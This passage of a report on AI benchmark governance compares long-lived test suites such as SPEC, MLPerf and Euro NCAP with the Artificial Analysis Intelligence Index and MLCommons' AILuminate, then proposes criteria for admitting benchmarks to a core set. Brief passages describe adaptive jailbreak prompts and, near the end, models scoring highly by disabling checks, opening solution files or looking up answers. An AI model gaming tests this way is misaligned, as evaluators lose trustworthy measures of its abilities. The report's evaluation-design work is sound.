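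MLPerf's weakness is that companies choose which parts of the suite to run. After the April 2026 round, Nvidia, AMD and Intel all claimed top places. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) found the results only partially comparable because the companies had used different models, scenarios and system configurations. Even with careful rules and thorough review, then, a shared suite can leave readers with much the same problem as the AI launches of late 2026. SPEC avoids this problem within each suite by withholding the overall score from any company that leaves out a program.

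### Euro NCAP

Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025) sets out the crash-testing programme's own procedures for selecting which cars to test. These procedures give manufacturers less control over what the public sees than AI developers have.

Euro NCAP reviews the criteria for its star ratings every three years. Under the 2026 rules, a car gets a score out of 100 for each of four stages of safety, from ordinary driving to the aftermath of a crash. Each stage has a minimum threshold, as autotrade.ie's *Updated Euro NCAP protocol to target post-crash safety of EV batteries* explains, and these thresholds determine the overall rating. A car therefore can't make up for poor protection in a crash with excellent results elsewhere, as it could if the rating were an average like GLUE's.

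The new rules also cover features that earlier generations of cars didn't need. To get five stars, a car must continuously track the driver's eyes and head and have physical controls for functions such as the horn and windscreen wipers, according to *Euro NCAP*, an article by the European road-safety group ETSC. Neither requirement is especially difficult to meet. Euro NCAP has made its tests stricter and has also changed what it tests as cars have changed.

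Manufacturers get long notice of such changes. *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* records that a roadmap from November 2022 named 2026, 2029 and 2032 as the dates for new procedures, which gave manufacturers more than three years to prepare for the 2026 changes. They may get much less time to study the final wording. The current version of the protocol on selecting and retesting cars is dated November 2025 and took effect in January 2026, though it was probably a small revision of an earlier text. Between revisions the rules can be very stable. Smy reports in *2026 ANCAP safety protocols are here* that the related Australasian programme has locked its 2026 protocols, which it developed with Euro NCAP, for three years.

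### What a steward could copy

| Suite | Steward | Size | Who chooses the tests | When the tests change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | University and DeepMind researchers | 9 tasks | Its creators | Never | Models passed the human baseline in about a year |
| SuperGLUE | University, Facebook and DeepMind researchers | 8 tasks | Its creators | Never | Models passed the human baseline in about 20 months |
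| Open LLM Leaderboard | Hugging Face | 6 tests in each version | The company | Once, all together | Closed in March 2025 |
| SPEC CPU | A consortium, mostly of vendors | 52 benchmarks | Members, by vote, partly from a public search | Every 3 to 11 years | In use, seventh version |
| MLPerf | MLCommons | Separate suites for training and inference | Working groups | In rounds, about every six months for inference | In use |
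| Euro NCAP | Euro NCAP | Four scored stages | Euro NCAP | Every three years | In use |

The suites that lasted have organisations whose regular work includes preparing the next version. GLUE depended on a group of researchers who had other work, and the Open LLM Leaderboard depended on one company continuing to pay for it. Better organisation may not explain the whole difference, since language models also improved far faster than cars did. But a steward without staff or money for the next version is likely to end up with a list of old tests, even if its first choices were good.

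A standards body could easily copy SPEC's overlap period by having developers report results on both the retiring test and its replacement for a few months. Readers could then see how the same models did on each. SPEC's experience suggests that these results may not give a reliable way to convert scores from one test to the other, but they would still show whether a surprising change in the rankings came from the models or from the tests.

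Base and peak scores also suit AI well. A developer could report one score with standard prompts, tools and computing budget, and another with the best setup it could find. Reporting both would serve ordinary buyers and people watching for dangerous abilities. SPEC makes the peak score optional, but the steward would probably have to require it for dangerous abilities, because a developer has little reason to try hard to get an alarming result.

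SPEC's ban on benchmark specials is harder to apply to AI models. The principle is sound, since a method that raises a model's score on one coding test should also help on other coding tasks. But SPEC can switch off a compiler optimisation and measure the difference, whereas nobody can easily remove the effect of one batch of documents from a trained model. A steward would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as a much lower score on new questions of the same kind.

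### Where the comparison with AI fails

Publishing a test can raise the scores of processors and cars only if somebody deliberately tunes the system to it, as Intel's compiler team did. SPEC sells the source code of its programs to anyone for $3,000 and gives it free to accredited universities, but a processor that has run the programs a thousand times runs them no faster. An AI model's score, however, can rise without anyone at the company intending it, because published questions can end up in the model's training data. An AI steward may therefore have to keep its questions secret, and would then lose much of the outside scrutiny that SPEC gets by letting everyone inspect its tests.

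GLUE, like most tests of what AI models can do, had a maximum score and could become saturated. A SPEC score has no maximum, because a faster machine always gets a higher number. SPEC's suites instead become outdated, mostly because their programs no longer resemble what people run. For the 2026 version, for instance, SPEC raised the memory used in some tests from 16 to 64 gigabytes to suit newer machines. Unlike a saturated test, a suite that is outdated in this way can still rank machines for years.

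Pace is probably the biggest difference. SPEC took about six years to prepare its latest version, and Silber-Chaussumier calls the work "always a catch-up game" because nobody can develop the tests ahead of the hardware. Models passed GLUE's human baseline in a little over a year, so even Euro NCAP's three-year cycle would be too slow. MLPerf's rounds are the closest match, but MLPerf can update its suite partly by adopting models that other people have already built, while a steward testing abilities has to find or write new questions.

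When Euro NCAP announces well in advance that it will reward physical controls, manufacturers build cars with physical controls, which is what it wants. But if a steward released an AI test's questions early, developers could train on them and raise their scores without much improving the underlying ability. The steward could still announce the subject early, for example that it will add a test of laboratory chemistry in a year, and keep the questions secret.

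## How do suites that are regularly refreshed work today?

Two organisations now treat keeping an AI test suite current as a permanent job. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, runs the Intelligence Index and sometimes changes its tests within weeks. MLCommons, the consortium behind MLPerf, runs a safety benchmark called AILuminate. MLCommons has written stricter rules about versions but has changed its tests far less.

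### The Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 of the index on 27 October 2026. The company runs all nine tests itself, and a model's score is the weighted average of its results.

| Category | Test | Weight | Tasks | What the model does | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | 91 | Produces documents for long business projects | Yes |
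| | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 657 | Carries out workflows in simulated business apps | Yes |
| | GDP.pdf | 5% | 100 | Answers questions about long professional documents | No |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 132 | Makes changes to real open-source software | Yes |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 66 | Does technical jobs by typing commands | No |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 15% | 70 | Carries out scientific research workflows | No |
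| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 10% | 40 | Solves research-level physics problems | Yes |
| General | AA-Omniscience 1.1 | 15% | 3,000 | Recalls facts, and loses marks for wrong guesses | Yes |
| | HLE-Diamond | 10% | 1,000 | Answers expert questions in many subjects | No |

"Private" marks the held-out tests.

Most of these tests produce a percentage, which goes directly into the average. AA-Briefcase instead produces an Elo rating, the system used in chess, based partly on which of two models did better work on the same task. Artificial Analysis converts the rating with the formula (Elo − 500) / 2000. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest rating, 1812, which becomes 65.6% and adds 9.8 points to its total. The company says it may adjust the numbers in this formula as models improve, which could change models' totals even if the tasks stay the same.

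In version 5, Artificial Analysis added two new tests, FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science, which together make up 30% of the weight. Three more tests, worth 35%, are revised versions of earlier ones. HLE-Diamond replaced Humanity's Last Exam. AA-Omniscience shrank from 6,000 questions to 3,000, partly because the company removed saturated questions and the 600 it had already published. For CritPt, the company started with 70 problems and dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts. The other four tests stayed from the previous version. The company removed GDPval-AA (professional tasks), SciCode (scientific programming) and AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents).

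FrontierCode 2.0 makes up 15% of the new index's score, but it came out on the same day as the index, so outsiders had no chance to examine it before the rankings depended on it. Its maker, Cognition, sells coding agents and keeps the tasks private.

**Private tests** made up about a fifth of the index's weight in June 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) raised their share to 40% on 4 September to stop developers from gaming the index. The share rose to 45% later that month and to 60% with version 5. The last increase came entirely from FrontierCode.

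To test a closed model, Artificial Analysis has to send its private questions to the developer's servers, or to those of a company hosting the model, so the questions are not fully secret. MLCommons has the same problem with AILuminate, and *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the ways a benchmark can fail. Keeping the answers private helps, but a developer that saved the questions could work out many of the answers.

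**Graders.** AI models grade much of the index. An OpenAI model is the only AI judge on four tests that together carry 45% of the weight. On HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience, it only compares each answer with the correct one, which leaves little room for favouritism. It has more discretion on FrontierCode, where it judges a software change against a list of criteria, although ordinary software tests also count. For AA-Briefcase, the company uses panels of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to reduce the risk that a judge favours models from its own developer.

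The choice of grader makes a small but noticeable difference. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the graders on three tests and updated a fourth. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points. For comparison, only one point separated first and second place when version 5 came out.

### How long a test stays in the index

The company's methodology page has a version history going back to January 2024. It doesn't list changes for the earliest versions, but from August 2025 it is detailed enough to show when most tests were added or removed.

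| Version | In use | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0–1.3 | January 2024 – February 2025 | None listed |
| 2.0 | February – August 2025 | None listed |
| 2.1, 2.2 | August 2025 | Added IFBench, AIME 2025 and AA-LCR; removed MATH-500 and AIME 2024 |
| 3.0 | September – December 2025 | Added Terminal-Bench Hard and τ²-Bench Telecom |
| 4.0 | January – June 2026 | Added GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience and CritPt; removed MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025 |
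| 4.1 | June – September 2026 | Removed IFBench; updated three tests |
| 4.2 | September 2026 | Added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf; removed GPQA Diamond |
| 4.3 | September – October 2026 | Moved to Terminal-Bench 4.0; replaced τ³-Banking with AutomationBench-AA |
| 5.0 | October – November 2026 | Added two tests, revised three and removed three |
| 5.0.1 | November 2026 onwards | Regraded CritPt |

Five of the tests that joined from August 2025 onwards have left completely. AIME 2025 lasted five months, GDPval-AA nine or ten, and IFBench, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, ten. The τ-bench tests of customer-service agents lasted a year across two versions, and AA-LCR lasted almost 15 months. The median stay was about ten months. Including the older tests would make it somewhat longer, as GPQA Diamond stayed for at least 13 months and SciCode for almost 15. These figures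 are minimums because both tests were already in the index when the detailed entries begin.

Individual versions of a test can disappear much faster. Terminal-Bench 2.1 lasted about three months. By the end of October, every test in the June 2026 index had been removed or replaced by a new version. GDPval-AA, which had the largest weight in June at 20% (Artificial Analysis, 2026), was among those removed.

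The company doesn't update the index on a fixed timetable. In its September announcement, it said it had held back updates to keep the index stable while developers launched major models, then brought some forward because the leading models were improving so quickly. It said it dropped IFBench and GPQA Diamond because they were saturated. This flexibility helps the index keep up, but developers and readers can't know which tests will count next month.

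It has also let the company drop tests that developers liked. Version 4.0 removed MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, which VentureBeat reported AI companies had long cited in their marketing. AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench were among the three most popular tests in developers' 2025 announcements.

Finding good replacements is harder than dropping old tests. Artificial Analysis built only two of the nine current tests itself, AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience, which make up 30% of the weight. The rest come from universities and other companies. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, thinks developers have a much clearer, though expensive, method for raising scores than anyone has for writing meaningful tests of the best models. A standards body would therefore probably need to keep paying for new tests.

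### What version 5 did to the results

Under version 4.3, the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the best closed one. Under version 5, the gap was 12 points. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, scored 46. Kimi's developer had not yet released the weights, and the best models people could download scored 32.

Artificial Analysis changed its tests in version 5, and the scores of even unchanged models moved apart. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53 when version 4.3 came out in September and 57 under version 5, while the open-weight GLM-5.3 fell from at least 42 to 32. A reader who didn't know the tests had changed could easily think that open models had suddenly fallen behind.

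The scores on individual tests show where the 12 points come from:

| Test | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Weight | Points of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 59% | 34% | 15% | 3.75 |
| HLE-Diamond | 68% | 37% | 10% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 46% | 28% at most | 15% | 2.7 at least |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 61% | 45% | 10% | 1.6 |
| **Total** | | | **50%** | **11.15 at least** |

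All four tests were new or revised in version 5. The other five tests have the same total weight as these four but together contributed less than one point. Kimi had the best score of any model on one of those five, Terminal-Bench 4.0.

One possible explanation is that open-weight developers had trained their models to do well on the older public tests, which didn't help on the private ones. This can explain at most part of the gap, because Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond, which are both public, account for more than half of it. The new tests may measure things at which the leading closed models are better. Either way, the 12-point gap is specific to these models and this mix of tests, and a steward that changes its list should expect similar surprises.

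A given score also means different things in different versions of the index. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 in August and 51 in September, after two updates to the index. The Decoder reported that the top score fell from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 arrived in January. People who reuse the scores have to watch for these changes. Sebastian Raschka (2026), who keeps an online gallery of language models, lists a model as "N/A" if it has no version 5 score, even if it had one under the previous version. Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5 to track models over time on one scale.

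A model's settings can matter even more than the version. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which costs ten times as much per task. This 23-point difference is nearly twice the gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi.

### AILuminate

AILuminate tests whether a chatbot gives harmful answers. MLCommons develops it with the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit owned by a Singapore government agency. Each test consists of one prompt and one reply, so it doesn't cover harm that builds up over a long conversation.

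The prompts cover 12 categories of hazard:

- **Physical:** violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and weapons of mass destruction and other indiscriminate weapons.
- **Non-physical:** non-violent crimes, hate, defamation, privacy and intellectual property.
- **Contextual:** sexual content, and specialised advice on medical, legal, financial or electoral matters.

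A contextual hazard is harmful in some products and acceptable in others, so people using the standard can leave those categories out.

Graders judge only the reply, not the prompt. For most crimes, a chatbot may describe the crime but must not enable, encourage or endorse it. According to Ghosh and colleagues, specialised advice passes if it includes a disclaimer, whether or not it is accurate. A dangerously wrong medical answer could therefore pass if it told the user to see a doctor.

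MLCommons paid three suppliers to write new prompts. It drew a practice set and an official set at random from the same pool, each with 12,000 prompts (1,000 per hazard). Developers can ask for the full practice set, and a tenth of it is public. The official set, which determines the grade, is secret. MLCommons also holds reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set and use to look for signs that a developer has tuned a model to the test.

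The practice prompts show developers what the test is like without revealing the official prompts. The two sets should be equally difficult, so if a model does much better on the practice prompts, its developer has probably trained it on them.

The prompt writers imagined two kinds of user: a naive one who asks directly for something harmful, and one who knows a little about AI safety and might, for example, pretend to be a researcher. Neither represents an expert attacker, who could succeed much more often. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval used software that adapted its prompts to the model under attack. The prompts' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps.

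The evaluator consists of several AI models that judge each reply. Some are safety classifiers that MLCommons trained further on human labels, using the majority label from three people for each reply. Others are general-purpose models with special instructions.

MLCommons also adjusts the certainty threshold each model must meet before its verdict counts as safe or unsafe. It measures certainty using entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to each verdict. Entropy is highest when "safe" and "unsafe" are equally probable, and close to zero when one of them has nearly all the probability.

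MLCommons keeps secret the exact models in its evaluator and the way it combines their verdicts. Otherwise, a developer could build the same evaluator into its chatbot and use it to block any reply that would fail. The chatbot would then get a perfect score even if it weren't perfectly safe. The secrecy is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from checking how accurate the evaluator is.

MLCommons bases its grades on the percentage of a system's replies that violate the standard, divided by the percentage for a reference system. For the reference system, it uses the worse score of the two safest open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters that it has tested. The last column below shows what each grade would require if the reference system failed on 2% of the official prompts, or 240 of them.

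| Grade | Rule | Violating replies out of 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of replies | 0–12 |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate | 13–120 |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate | 121–359 |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times | 360–719 |
| Poor | 3 times or more | 720 or more |

As small open models become safer, the reference rate should fall, and most grades should become harder to earn without any change to the prompts. If the rate fell from 2% to 1%, a chatbot that failed on 1.8% of prompts would drop from Good to Fair. This is a good way to keep a test demanding, but readers can then learn little from a grade alone about how often a chatbot gives harmful answers.

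The evaluator is designed to miss few unsafe replies, and it wrongly flags many safe ones as a result. The ratio partly corrects for this, because the same evaluator also judges the reference system. The Excellent grade has no such correction, so even a flawless chatbot would fail to earn it if the evaluator wrongly flagged just two safe replies in every thousand. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the margin of error on a result can span more than one grade.

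A refusal always counts as safe under these rules, so a chatbot that refused every request could get top marks. The Safety Index that Artificial Analysis announced on 1 December 2026 addresses this by also measuring whether models answer harmless requests. It is separate from the Intelligence Index.

**Rules against tuning.** MLCommons discourages techniques that raise a score without making the system correspondingly safer. For example, a developer must not study the hazard categories and train its chatbot to refuse questions on those topics. A developer that advertises a result must sell the system that MLCommons tested, with the same weights, system prompt and safety features. MLCommons checks this through technical means and developers' declarations. It may respond to violations by correcting the record publicly or restricting use of its trademarks, and even an accidental violation can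 lead to a permanent ban.

Anyone publishing a result must give the version number. Results from a retired version must carry a prominent statement that they are "obsolete" and that nobody should rely on them to assess safety or make decisions. People may run a retired version only for internal development or for scientific publications that also report results from the newest version. This is stricter than SPEC's rule, which only requires people to disclose that the version is retired. A core set could copy the stricter rule almost unchanged.

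### How current AILuminate is

The obsolescence rule has had little use so far. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) described an early version, which came out that April. The paper on v1.0 followed in 2025, and v1.0 is still the latest version that MLCommons lists. MLCommons may have rotated some of the secret prompts since then, but the categories and the grading scale are the same.

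MLCommons has put more effort into expanding the suite. It has added results in French, and its website lists a Chinese version as available in one place and still in development in another. It has also released a draft benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The benchmark measures how much less safe a system becomes under attack, using text alone or text with images. The draft covers open-weight models but doesn't name them, because MLCommons withholds names until a benchmark is finished.

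MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports that the consortium has tested 109 models. MLCommons largely chose the first ones itself, starting with those from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it considered the developers of greatest public interest. Companies that sponsored the project could also have their systems included, and others can now request a test through a form, though they are not required to. The results reach a wider audience through publications such as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which has a section on AILuminate.

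### Money, control and recourse

| | Intelligence Index | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Steward | A private company | A non-profit industry consortium |
| Income | Subscriptions and other services | Sponsors and other contributions |
| Who decides on the tests | The company | A working group, by consensus |
| Who runs the tests | The company | MLCommons |
| What is public | Weights, settings, many of the prompts and a history of changes | Hazard definitions, some practice prompts and grade thresholds |
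| What is secret | Questions or answers for 60% of the weight | Official prompts and the make-up of the evaluator |
| Newest version | 5.0.1 (November 2026) | Safety v1.0; Jailbreak v0.5, a draft |

Both stewards get money from companies whose models they test. Artificial Analysis (2025) advertised subscriptions from $3,000 a quarter and help with benchmarking to AI labs and other businesses. In November 2026 it launched a benchmark in partnership with Google DeepMind, whose models it ranks. At MLCommons, sponsors help pay for AILuminate, and the working group includes people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. None of this shows that anyone has skewed a result, but a standards body would need its own budget to avoid the same suspicion.

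That budget might need to be large if the steward ran the tests itself. In June, the most expensive model then available cost Artificial Analysis $1.78 per task. In version 5, Claude Fable 5.1 cost $13.04 per task, partly because the tasks had become longer and harder.

How the two make decisions probably explains much of the difference in speed. Artificial Analysis can replace a test as soon as its own staff agree. At MLCommons, anyone can join the working group, and eight teams with volunteer leaders developed v1.0. A developer with a complaint about the MLCommons test can therefore help change it, which isn't possible at Artificial Analysis, but may wait a long time for the result.

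Developers have less recourse over an individual score. They can run the public tests in the Intelligence Index themselves and compare the results, and they can recommend a temperature setting for their model. The company that runs the index has also fixed mistakes. For example, it regraded SciCode because correct but slow programs had failed by exceeding the time limit. MLCommons says it may update published AILuminate results when problems come up. But neither the index's methodology nor the AILuminate paper describes a formal appeal process, and a developer that disputes a result on secret questions cannot check it. SPEC can let a committee of rival companies review each result before publication because they all have the test programs. A steward with secret tests would need to give that job to an independent reviewer who is allowed to see the questions.

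## What should qualify a benchmark for the set?

Since every developer would have to spend effort on a bad test, the steward should check each candidate before admitting it to the core set. One workable procedure has eight steps:

1. State the claim that a score on the test should support.
2. Look for tests that might support it.
3. Check that each candidate measures what the claim is about.
4. Audit the tasks and the grader.
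5. Measure how much scores vary by chance.
6. Check that the test is neither too easy nor too hard.
7. Run a trial on several models.
8. Publish the decision and the reasons for it.

The first three steps mostly take reading and thought, so the steward can drop weak candidates before the next four, which take experts' time and computing power.

### What official guidance covers

AI 800-2, NIST's January 2026 draft, comes closest to official instructions for these steps. NIST wrote it for technical staff who evaluate AI systems, and following it is voluntary. Under the first part, evaluators should define their objective and select benchmarks that fit it. The second part covers designing the test procedure, recording its settings, tracking results and finding bugs. Under the third, evaluators should estimate the uncertainty in their results, share the details and data, and limit their claims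 to what the evidence supports. The draft also lists emerging practices, such as releasing transcripts, which are full records of what a model did during a test.

NIST closed comments on its January draft on 31 March and doesn't appear to have published a final version by early December 2026. International guidance from July still links to that draft. The final version might have a different name. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that a September order told US agencies to replace "AI" with "SI", for superintelligence. NIST has since given its November draft on uplift the number SP 2400-801.

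The July guidance is the first best-practice document from NAAIMES, the network of government institutes. It builds on the NIST draft and is written for outside evaluators who use existing tests. NAAIMES advises them to write down what each candidate benchmark claims to measure, read some of the tasks themselves, and consider its difficulty, cost and risk of contamination. But NAAIMES doesn't say how many faulty tasks are too many or how much noise is acceptable. A steward would have to set those limits, preferably before looking at any candidate.

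### The claim and the candidates

Writing down the claim a benchmark should support before choosing the benchmark stops the steward from picking a popular test and then inventing a reason for it. "This model is good at programming" is too vague to test, whereas "This model can repair more of the faults that users report in open-source Python projects, without human help" makes clear what the tasks should look like and what the score leaves out. NAAIMES also advises evaluators to measure the parts of an ability separately, so that weakness in one doesn't distort the result for another.

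Many evaluators start their search with public benchmarks, and a steward could also issue an open call for submissions, like the one SPEC used for its processor programs. Both methods will mostly find tests that software can grade, because those are cheap to run. NAAIMES warns that automatic grading pushes evaluators towards abilities that are easy to score instead of those they care about. The steward should therefore keep a public list of abilities for which it found no good test.

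### Does the test measure the right thing?

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) makes eight recommendations about construct validity. The most demanding is to measure only the ability in question. Hugging Face's mathematics test did not do this, because its software rejected correct answers over their formatting, so the score partly measured formatting. The paper also recommends using a representative set of tasks and analysing the errors that models make, which would have exposed the formatting problem.

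The evidence a steward needs depends on how the test relates to the claim it is meant to support. NAAIMES distinguishes tests that measure an ability directly, tests of something related to it, and tests that predict a result in the real world. A direct test needs good coverage of the relevant tasks. A related one, such as a set of hacking exercises that stands in for real attacks, needs an argument from experts about why the two are related. To predict real-world results, the steward should compare scores with them.

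A valid test can still be redundant if it measures what another test on the list already measures. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 100 publications that criticise benchmarks, some of which found that scores on safety benchmarks closely follow general capability. A developer could then present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety. The steward can check for this overlap by comparing a candidate's results with those of the listed tests. Because the review only collected criticism, it shows what can go wrong with benchmarks but not how often.

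A checklist can help narrow the list of candidates early on. For *BetterBench*, Reuel and colleagues interviewed more than 20 policymakers, developers, researchers and users, and drew up 46 criteria for a good benchmark. They then scored 24 benchmarks, with at least two team members scoring each one. A benchmark got 15 points for fully meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 for mentioning it without meeting it, and 0 otherwise. The team considered an average of 10 reasonably good. Quality varied widely, and most of the benchmarks neither reported the statistical significance of their results nor made them easy to replicate. These findings date from 2024 and describe an older generation of tests.

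The averages also hide serious gaps. A benchmark could get full marks on ten of the fourteen design criteria and nothing on the other four, and still average 10.7. Those four could be defining the ability, explaining how the tasks relate to it, involving experts in the subject, and validating the automatic grader. A steward should make criteria like these compulsory. It would also have to adapt the criteria that reward public data and code, since a test that keeps its questions secret to protect itself would lose points for doing so.

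### Auditing the tasks and the grader

Even a well-documented test can contain tasks that nobody could pass. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had an AI agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent looked for three kinds of fault:

- **Instructions:** the prompt leaves out something the model needs, such as the order in which to sort a list.
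- **Environment:** the computer that the model works on lacks a program the task requires.
- **Evaluation:** the grader rejects correct answers, accepts wrong ones or relies on a wrong answer key.

The agent rated a fault as major if it made the task unsolvable, and found at least one in 25.7% of the tasks.

| Subject | Benchmarks | Tasks | Tasks with a major fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | 22 | 3,900 | 42.2% |
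| Medicine | 17 | 4,014 | 41.5% |
| Professional work | 8 | 1,160 | 38.4% |
| Science | 15 | 3,233 | 25.7% |
| Images and other media | 37 | 8,330 | 24.7% |
| Agents and tool use | 23 | 3,337 | 20.6% |
| Retrieving information | 8 | 2,210 | 17.1% |
| Coding | 24 | 5,041 | 14.1% |
| Mathematics | 14 | 3,060 | 13.2% |

Wang and colleagues took commonly used benchmarks from five recent model launches and added others from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a major AI conference, so the sample was not random. They kept only tests that assess general-purpose models and have verifiable answers. This excluded tests that depend on subjective judgement, which may be even harder to grade fairly.

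The auditor also makes mistakes. When human reviewers checked 56 of the major faults it had reported, they fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. If the 73% rate held for every benchmark, about 19% of tasks would have a major fault. The auditor also misses faults. It found 14 of the 21 faults for which the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently proposed fixes, and 62.5% and 83.3% of the known faults on two scientific benchmarks. The true figure could therefore be above or below 25.7%, but it is high enough to justify auditing every candidate.

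Faulty tasks also affect results. When Wang and colleagues removed them, average performance rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and some models changed rank. Scores should rise if the removed tasks were impossible, so the change in rankings matters more to a steward.

An AI auditor is well suited to a first review, but experts should check everything it flags and a random sample of what it passes. For secret tests, the steward should run the auditor on its own computers with an open-weight model, so that no developer receives the questions.

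The grader needs its own check, especially on safety tests, where evaluation faults made up 51% of all faults. If an AI model does the grading, NAAIMES recommends comparing its verdicts with people's on a representative sample. Bad grading can distort other measurements even more than the score. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes wrong answers in the key for τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. An agent that confidently gave the right answer could lose the point and also look overconfident. When the researchers used only verified tasks, almost every agent scored better at predicting its own failures.

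### How much of the score is chance?

A model can get different scores on two runs of the same test, even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. This is partly because of how providers process requests in batches. The score also depends on which tasks were chosen, since another set of equally good tasks would have produced a somewhat different score.

For a test with n tasks, each run k times, the standard error of the average score is

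SE = √(T/n + R/(nk))

T is the variance in the model's chance of success from one task to another. R is the average variance between attempts at the same task. Adding tasks reduces both terms, but repeating runs reduces only the R term, so a steward can't make up for a very small number of tasks by running the test more often. NIST's companion document, AI 800-3, presents a statistical model that separates these sources of variation.

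Repeats are still worthwhile, because they show whether a model is reliable. Two agents could both score 70%, with one always solving the same 70% of tasks and the other having a 70% chance on every task. Over five attempts, the first agent would succeed every time on 70% of the tasks, and the second on about 17% (0.7⁵). A company could give the first agent the work it is known to do well, but would have to check everything the second one did.

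The Princeton University researchers measured this kind of difference in 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They made more than 500 benchmark runs, five per task, and used 12 measures of reliability. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. Agents often handled technical failures well but went wrong when someone reworded an instruction without changing its meaning.

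The researchers call these results preliminary because they used few benchmarks. They were also urging NIST to adopt their own way of measuring reliability, and newer models may do better. But the case for repeated runs doesn't depend on these models, because a single run can't distinguish the two agents in the example above. A steward should prefer tests that allow repeated runs and reworded prompts.

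### Difficulty and the trial

On a test for comparing models, the best model should score well below the maximum and weaker ones should score above chance. Grading errors can make the real maximum lower than it looks. If correct answers are marked wrong on 10% of tasks, a perfect model will score about 90%, and a model at 88% has almost no room to improve. Tests also quickly become too easy, so a steward should favour candidates whose makers can write harder tasks.

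Every model may score zero on a test meant to warn of dangerous abilities, either because the models lack those abilities or because the tasks are broken. The steward should first have human experts complete the tasks to show that they are possible.

The trial should include strong and weak models, both open and closed, from several developers. It can also test the instructions. If two teams run the same model and their results differ by more than chance would explain, the instructions are probably incomplete.

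People should read transcripts from the trial as well as scores. NAAIMES lists several ways a model can get a high score without doing the task, such as finding the answers online, disabling a check that it would fail, or opening a solution file left in the test environment. Transcripts also improve the audit, so the steward should repeat it after the trial. Working from the task files alone, Wang and colleagues' auditor rated as major only about half of the faults that it rated as major when it had transcripts.

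The standards body should then publish its decision with the evidence, the test's known weaknesses, and any financial ties between the people who made the test and the people who approved it. Outsiders need time to object before the scores count, and they didn't get it with FrontierCode 2.0.

### Rules for running the test

Admitting a test without fixing how developers run it would leave the old problem of incomparable scores. The rules should cover at least these points:

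| Item | What to fix | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Exact version, including the grader | Different harnesses can change a score by up to 20 points |
| Model | Version, hosting company, and whether safeguards are on | Some hosts run compressed or badly configured copies |
| Prompts | Wording and any worked examples | Models can be sensitive to small changes |
| Tools | Which ones, and whether they include internet access | A model could look up the answers |
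| Computing budget | Reasoning effort, and limits on length, time and cost | More reasoning usually raises scores |
| Attempts | Number per task, and how they count | Extra attempts can raise a score dramatically |
| Repeats | Number of full runs, for example five | One run may be lucky or unlucky |
| Error bars | The formula, and which kinds of chance it covers | Readers need to know whether a gap is real |
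| Records | Full logs of the tasks and the grading | Reviewers need them to investigate odd results |

A benchmark's rule on attempts can affect scores more than the choice of model. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each task on each attempt. It will score about 30% with one attempt, but about 83% if any success in five attempts counts (1 − 0.7⁵). Both scores are legitimate, but they shouldn't appear in the same column. The higher one may suit a test of dangerous abilities, since an attacker can often try again.

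NAAIMES advises always scoring every model the same way, but allows more flexibility in prompts and settings. A prompt that works badly with one model may hide what that model can do. If the core set used base and peak scores like SPEC's, developers could choose their own prompts for the peak score.

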